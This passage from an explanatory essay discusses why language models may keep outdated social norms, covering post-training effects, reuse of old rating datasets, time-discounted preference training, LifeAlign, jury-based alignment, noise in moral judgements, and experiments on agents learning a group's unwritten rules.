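Bhatia and colleagues didn't study pretraining either, but one of their results bears on it. The Llama and Qwen models had learned from different pretraining text, yet the same post-training examples pushed both towards the same stance. If that holds more widely, a developer who pretrains a new model on newer text and then reuses the old examples will get much of the old stance back. The models tested were small, with at most 8 billion weights, but Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 report of a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

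### How post-training outweighs newer text

A short calculation shows how a real change in the pretrained model can almost disappear. Suppose a model can answer a request by an older standard or a newer one, and post-training gives a higher reward to the older one. The usual objective is to raise the reward without moving too far from the pretrained model. From the solution that Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out, the odds of the older standard become

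odds after = odds before × e^(βΔ)

Here Δ is the extra reward for the older standard, and β is larger when training lets the model move further from its pretrained behaviour. Suppose newer text reduces the pretrained model's use of the older standard from 60% to 40%. The table gives the share of answers that follow the older standard after post-training.

| Strength of post-training (βΔ) | With old pretraining text | With newer pretraining text | Effect of the newer text |
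|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 1 | 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| 3 | 97% | 93% | 4 points |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.0% | Under 1 point |

The first row fits what Bhatia and colleagues found with ordinary rankings. When both answers in a pair take the same stance, neither stance is rewarded more, so the odds don't change. Supervised fine-tuning can shift the odds further than any row in the table, because in the mathematical ideal the example answer has a probability of 100%, whatever the model preferred before. Real training stops short of these ideals, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size in any actual model.

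A developer could try to get round this problem by telling the finished model to use the newer standard. Dierking and colleagues tested whether models still follow such instructions after one-sided training. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end of six cultural scales, such as collectivism to individualism. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable actions, one for each end of the scale.

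After supervised fine-tuning on a small fraction of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, and by the end Llama 3.1 almost never followed them. In most of the failures, the model also couldn't identify which of the two actions matched the other view, so it wasn't simply refusing.

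The loss was largely reversible. A little extra training on matching actions to views raised Llama's success at both tasks above 90%, and its default answers mostly stayed on the side it had been trained to take. Models that wrote answers in their own words also kept their flexibility longer than models that chose between two options.

Dierking and colleagues say their experiments don't describe deployed models, which learn from a mixture of objectives. The results still suggest a risk for anyone who relies on prompts to update norms. If nearly all the examples reflect an older standard, a model may lose some of its ability to recognise the newer one, even when its pretraining text described it. Nobody has run the experiment with an older and a newer norm instead of two cultural values.

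### Old judgements in new research

Researchers reuse old judgements. Social Chemistry 101 contains 292,000 rules of thumb about conduct, which American annotators judged between November 2019 and May 2020. Most of the rules have a single annotator. In August 2024, Galarnyk and colleagues asked models about 400 of these rules that had 50 annotators each. The judgements were by then more than four years old, and the COVID-19 pandemic had begun while the annotators were working. Views on going to work with a cold, for example, could easily have changed in that time. Galarnyk and colleagues list the gap among their study's limitations.

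HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, dates from 2022. Bhatia and colleagues still trained models on it in 2025, and it supplied two of the six tasks in another 2025 study, *LifeAlign*. WildChat is newer, but its answers came from GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues think its neutral slant comes from that model's habit of giving neutral replies. A model fine-tuned on WildChat today learns the caution of a model from the early 2020s.

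These are all research uses, so they don't show which examples or ratings commercial developers reuse. Most of what annotators said about everyday conduct in 2020 probably still holds, because manners have changed very little in twenty years. Judgements about contested opinions, new technology and terms for groups of people are more likely to be outdated.

Written principles are easier to keep current because a new version replaces the old one. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, has a version dated 18 August 2026. But a principle such as "be respectful" can keep the same wording for decades while people change their minds about what is respectful. The model then has to learn what counts as respectful from another source, possibly from old examples.

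If post-training materials carry over from one model to the next, models' values should resemble each other more than people's do. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that they do. It compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022, using ten scales for values such as tradition, power and self-direction. The models clustered at the edge of the human range, and most were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country did.

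Zhang and colleagues attribute the clustering to the way developers align their models, but their comparison can't establish the cause because the models were also trained on much of the same web text. The models responded to 625 written scenarios while the people answered a survey, so some of the distance between the two groups may come from the different questions.

The evidence that values persist between generations is even weaker. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, released about two years apart, both came closest to the same type among five human types, a rare one that scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are from the same generation, came closest to different types, so the human type nearest to a model is a poor guide to what it inherited.

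Models' values are also hard to correct. Zhang and colleagues call this "rigidity", and Lee, Lee and Cho (2026) call it "inertia" in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*. Part of the evidence for rigidity is weak. In one test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong guess about which emoji belonged with a tweet, which shows consistency but is only weak evidence about their values. Zhang and colleagues also report that a simple prompt can change some values, while others require further training.

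### Giving recent ratings more weight

Developers who have ratings from several years could give the newer ones more weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son et al., 2024) takes this approach, according to *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2026).

A basic version changes one term in DPO. For each pair of answers, DPO calculates a margin r, which grows as the model comes to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. Training then reduces the loss −log σ(r), where σ converts the margin into a probability. To discount old ratings, multiply the loss for a rating that is k years old by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1:

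L = −Σ γ^k log σ(r)

If γ is 0.5, a rating loses half its weight each year. For a single question that many people have rated, σ(r) converges during this training to the weighted share of raters who preferred a given answer.

Suppose 100 people rate the same pair of answers in each of three years, and the share who prefer the newer standard rises from 30% in 2022 to 50% in 2024 and 70% in 2026. The second column of the table shows the weighted share. The third column shows a case where opinion stays at 50%, but only 40% of the 2026 raters choose the newer standard because they are an unusual group.

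| Weight left after one year (γ) | Opinion has risen to 70% | Opinion is still 50%, but the last group is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 50% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 59% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 42% |

A stronger discount makes the model more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second. With γ at 0.5, the error caused by the unusual group rises from about 3 points to 8. That discount also makes the 300 ratings only about as informative as 162 equally weighted ones.

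The right discount depends on how fast a norm is changing, so a single value of γ for the whole collection would suit few norms. Acceptance of crying in public, for example, has changed far more slowly than opinion on same-sex marriage did. The method also needs ratings from several dates, because ratings all collected in the same month lose weight equally and the result doesn't change.

### Methods that protect old preferences

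*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, the tendency of a model trained on new preferences to forget earlier ones. The paper lists changing social norms among the reasons for the work, but several parts of its method would make it harder to update a model's norms when they needed to change.

LifeAlign first changes the DPO loss to −(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r). If the model already favours the preferred answer with a probability of 90%, the added factor (1 − σ(r))² is 0.01, so the pair has almost no effect on training. At 30% the factor is 0.49, so the pair still has considerable influence. This focuses training on preferences the model hasn't yet learned, including a new norm.

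The method also replays stored examples from earlier tasks. Once a model begins to adopt a new norm, its outputs differ from the stored examples of the old one, and the same factor gives those examples more influence. They then pull the model back towards the old norm.

A final step compares the new change in the model's weights with past changes. LifeAlign splits the new change into a part that lies in the same directions as earlier ones and a part that doesn't. It keeps the second part whole and multiplies the first by λ, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5. In a simplified case, suppose an earlier round of training added the change v to the weights, and reversing a norm requires taking v away again. The reversal lies entirely along an old direction, so LifeAlign halves it:

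v − 0.5v = 0.5v

Half of the old change remains. The step is meant to prevent damage to earlier learning, much as the locality test does in knowledge editing, but it cannot detect earlier preferences that are now wrong.

Li and colleagues tested the method on six tasks in succession, including harmlessness and truthfulness. Its average score after the last task was 37.7, compared with 32.2 for ordinary replay and 38.0 for a model trained on all six at once. That is a good result for a developer who wants to add medical advice without losing politeness. No task included a question whose preferred answer changed over time, so the scores don't measure how the method would handle a changed norm.

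### Replacing the judges

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a way to change whose judgements guide a model without repeating the whole alignment process. A developer starts with a large set of ratings from many people and uses it to learn a small number of basic scoring functions, each of which might correspond to a consideration such as fairness or authority. Each person's preferences are then a list of weights on those functions, so someone who cares twice as much about fairness as about authority has twice the weight on fairness.

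The language model proposes several answers to a user's request. A "jury" of personal scoring models ranks them, and a voting rule selects the winner. As norms change, the developer asks new people a few questions and calculates their weights from their answers, without changing the basic functions or the language model. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights.

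The developer keeps the jury current by retaining only members recruited within the last ω periods. Freedman proves an upper limit on the distance between the jury's values and the present population's. The limit has three parts, which come from errors in estimating each person's weights, the small size of the jury, and the jury's age. The part due to age equals (ω − 1)δ/2, where δ is the most that the population's values move in one period. If values move by at most 0.02 a year, a jury with five years of members can be out of date by at most 4 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.04 on the same scale. A jury recruited entirely this year has no error from age, but it represents the population less reliably because it has only a fifth as many members.

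The demonstration used simulated populations from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Freedman set their moral weights by hand, giving the earliest more concern for authority and purity, and asked juries from each about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Most juries from different centuries chose different answers. This shows that the method responds to changes in values, but Freedman had put those changes in.

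The fixed parts of the system could become outdated too. New jurors answer questions from the original set, so a norm for a technology invented since then would never come up. If people begin to care about something that the basic functions don't represent, no combination of weights can express it. The jury can also choose only among answers the model proposes. If one-sided post-training has made the model unable to write by the newer standard, even a perfectly current jury will have no answer that meets it to choose.

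Dierking and colleagues suggest changing the training target more directly. In their method, the developer specifies how often a model's answers should express each view, and training balances that target against the usual reward. The developer could take the percentages from a recent survey and record its date. In two small preliminary tests, the method moved models closer to the target. The developer would still have to repeat that part of post-training after each new survey.

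### Real change or noise?

Discounting and replacing the jury both treat any difference between old and new judgements as a change worth following. But people also change their answers for reasons unrelated to norms. Keswani and colleagues measured how often this happens on questions involving a serious moral choice.

Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years of life gained, number of dependent children, alcohol use and past violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions over about two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make them harder to remember. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

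On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

This instability made people harder to predict. The researchers divided participants by how consistent their repeated answers and fitted models were. A DPO-like method had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were inconsistent on both than for the 147 who were consistent on both. In three of four comparisons, predictions for the inconsistent group also got worse as more time passed since training.

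Two weeks is too short for a social norm to change much, so these results are best read as a measure of background noise. Random changes of mind largely cancel out in a big sample, but they make a trend look smaller than it is. Suppose 10% of answers are the opposite of what the person would normally say. True support of 60% then appears as 58%, and 70% appears as 66%, so a 10-point rise looks like an 8-point rise. With only a few dozen raters, as in some collections of judgements, chance differences could easily exceed the real change.

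Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore changes that come from tiredness or inattention. It is often impossible to tell from people's choices alone which kind of change has occurred. Nearly half of the participants took fewer of the patients' characteristics into account as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the developer should prefer the later ones. Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

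A developer tracking a group's norm can use some checks that don't work for one person. The developer can put the same question to fresh participants, whose answers should show the change again if it was real but not if tiredness caused it. The developer can also ask what people think others expect. By Cristina Bicchieri's definition, a norm may not have changed yet if private opinions have shifted but those beliefs haven't, as with the married men in Riyadh. The model falls further behind while these checks are done.

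These checks can establish that a change is real, but a developer may still not want to follow it because of what caused it. A misleading campaign could shift opinion for years. So could language models, if people pick up a model's standards and then apply them when rating model outputs. Some people would call the recent fall in Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations a legitimate change of mind, and others would call it a step backwards. More data on the size of the fall won't settle that disagreement, and a developer takes a side whether it follows the change or ignores it.

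### Learning norms from the group

A model might not need an up-to-date store of norms if it could learn a group's rules by taking part, as a new employee does. It would then pick up the rules the group enforces now, including unwritten ones.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this in small groups of AI agents that worked together on difficult exam questions. Two established agents followed a hidden rule. If a newcomer broke it, they replied only "No response." and withheld their reasoning, which the newcomer needed to improve its answers. The 48 rules were artificial, such as including a particular symbol or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", so no model could have learned them as norms from its training text.

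The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a small model. With only a record of its last ten discussions, it hardly ever followed the rules, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, in the same set-up didn't solve the problem. The newcomer did considerably better when Wynn and colleagues added a separate component that studied the group's behaviour and edited each message to fit, but success still varied a great deal with the kind of rule and the model used in the component.

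The researchers then gave the established agents some personal habits that nobody enforced. A newcomer could ignore these habits and still get full replies, but it copied them along with the rule. Systems that followed the rule better also copied more habits. In one case the rule required a single symbol, but the component's written description of the rule listed that symbol, a triangle and two irrelevant words as requirements for every message.

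Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up space, such as opening with a sonnet. The systems still copied these habits. By contrast, children in similar experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. Most systems became less accurate and worse at following the real rule. For the strongest component, which ran on Gemma 4 31B, both measures fell by more than half.

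Other people's reactions separate a norm from a habit, as in Leibo and colleagues' definition. A model that can't use those reactions might be deployed in an office where the manager likes exclamation marks and treat them as required for everyone.

People explain themselves to newcomers and make exceptions, and most of their norms resemble ones that a model has already read about. These agents enforced an artificial rule by silence, which gave the newcomer none of that help, so the failures may overstate how badly a model would do in an ordinary workplace. But the agents also applied one rule to every message, and few human groups are so consistent. Wynn and colleagues' newcomer was also a small model. Stronger models powered the added components, but the study doesn't show how a leading model would do as the newcomer with the same components.
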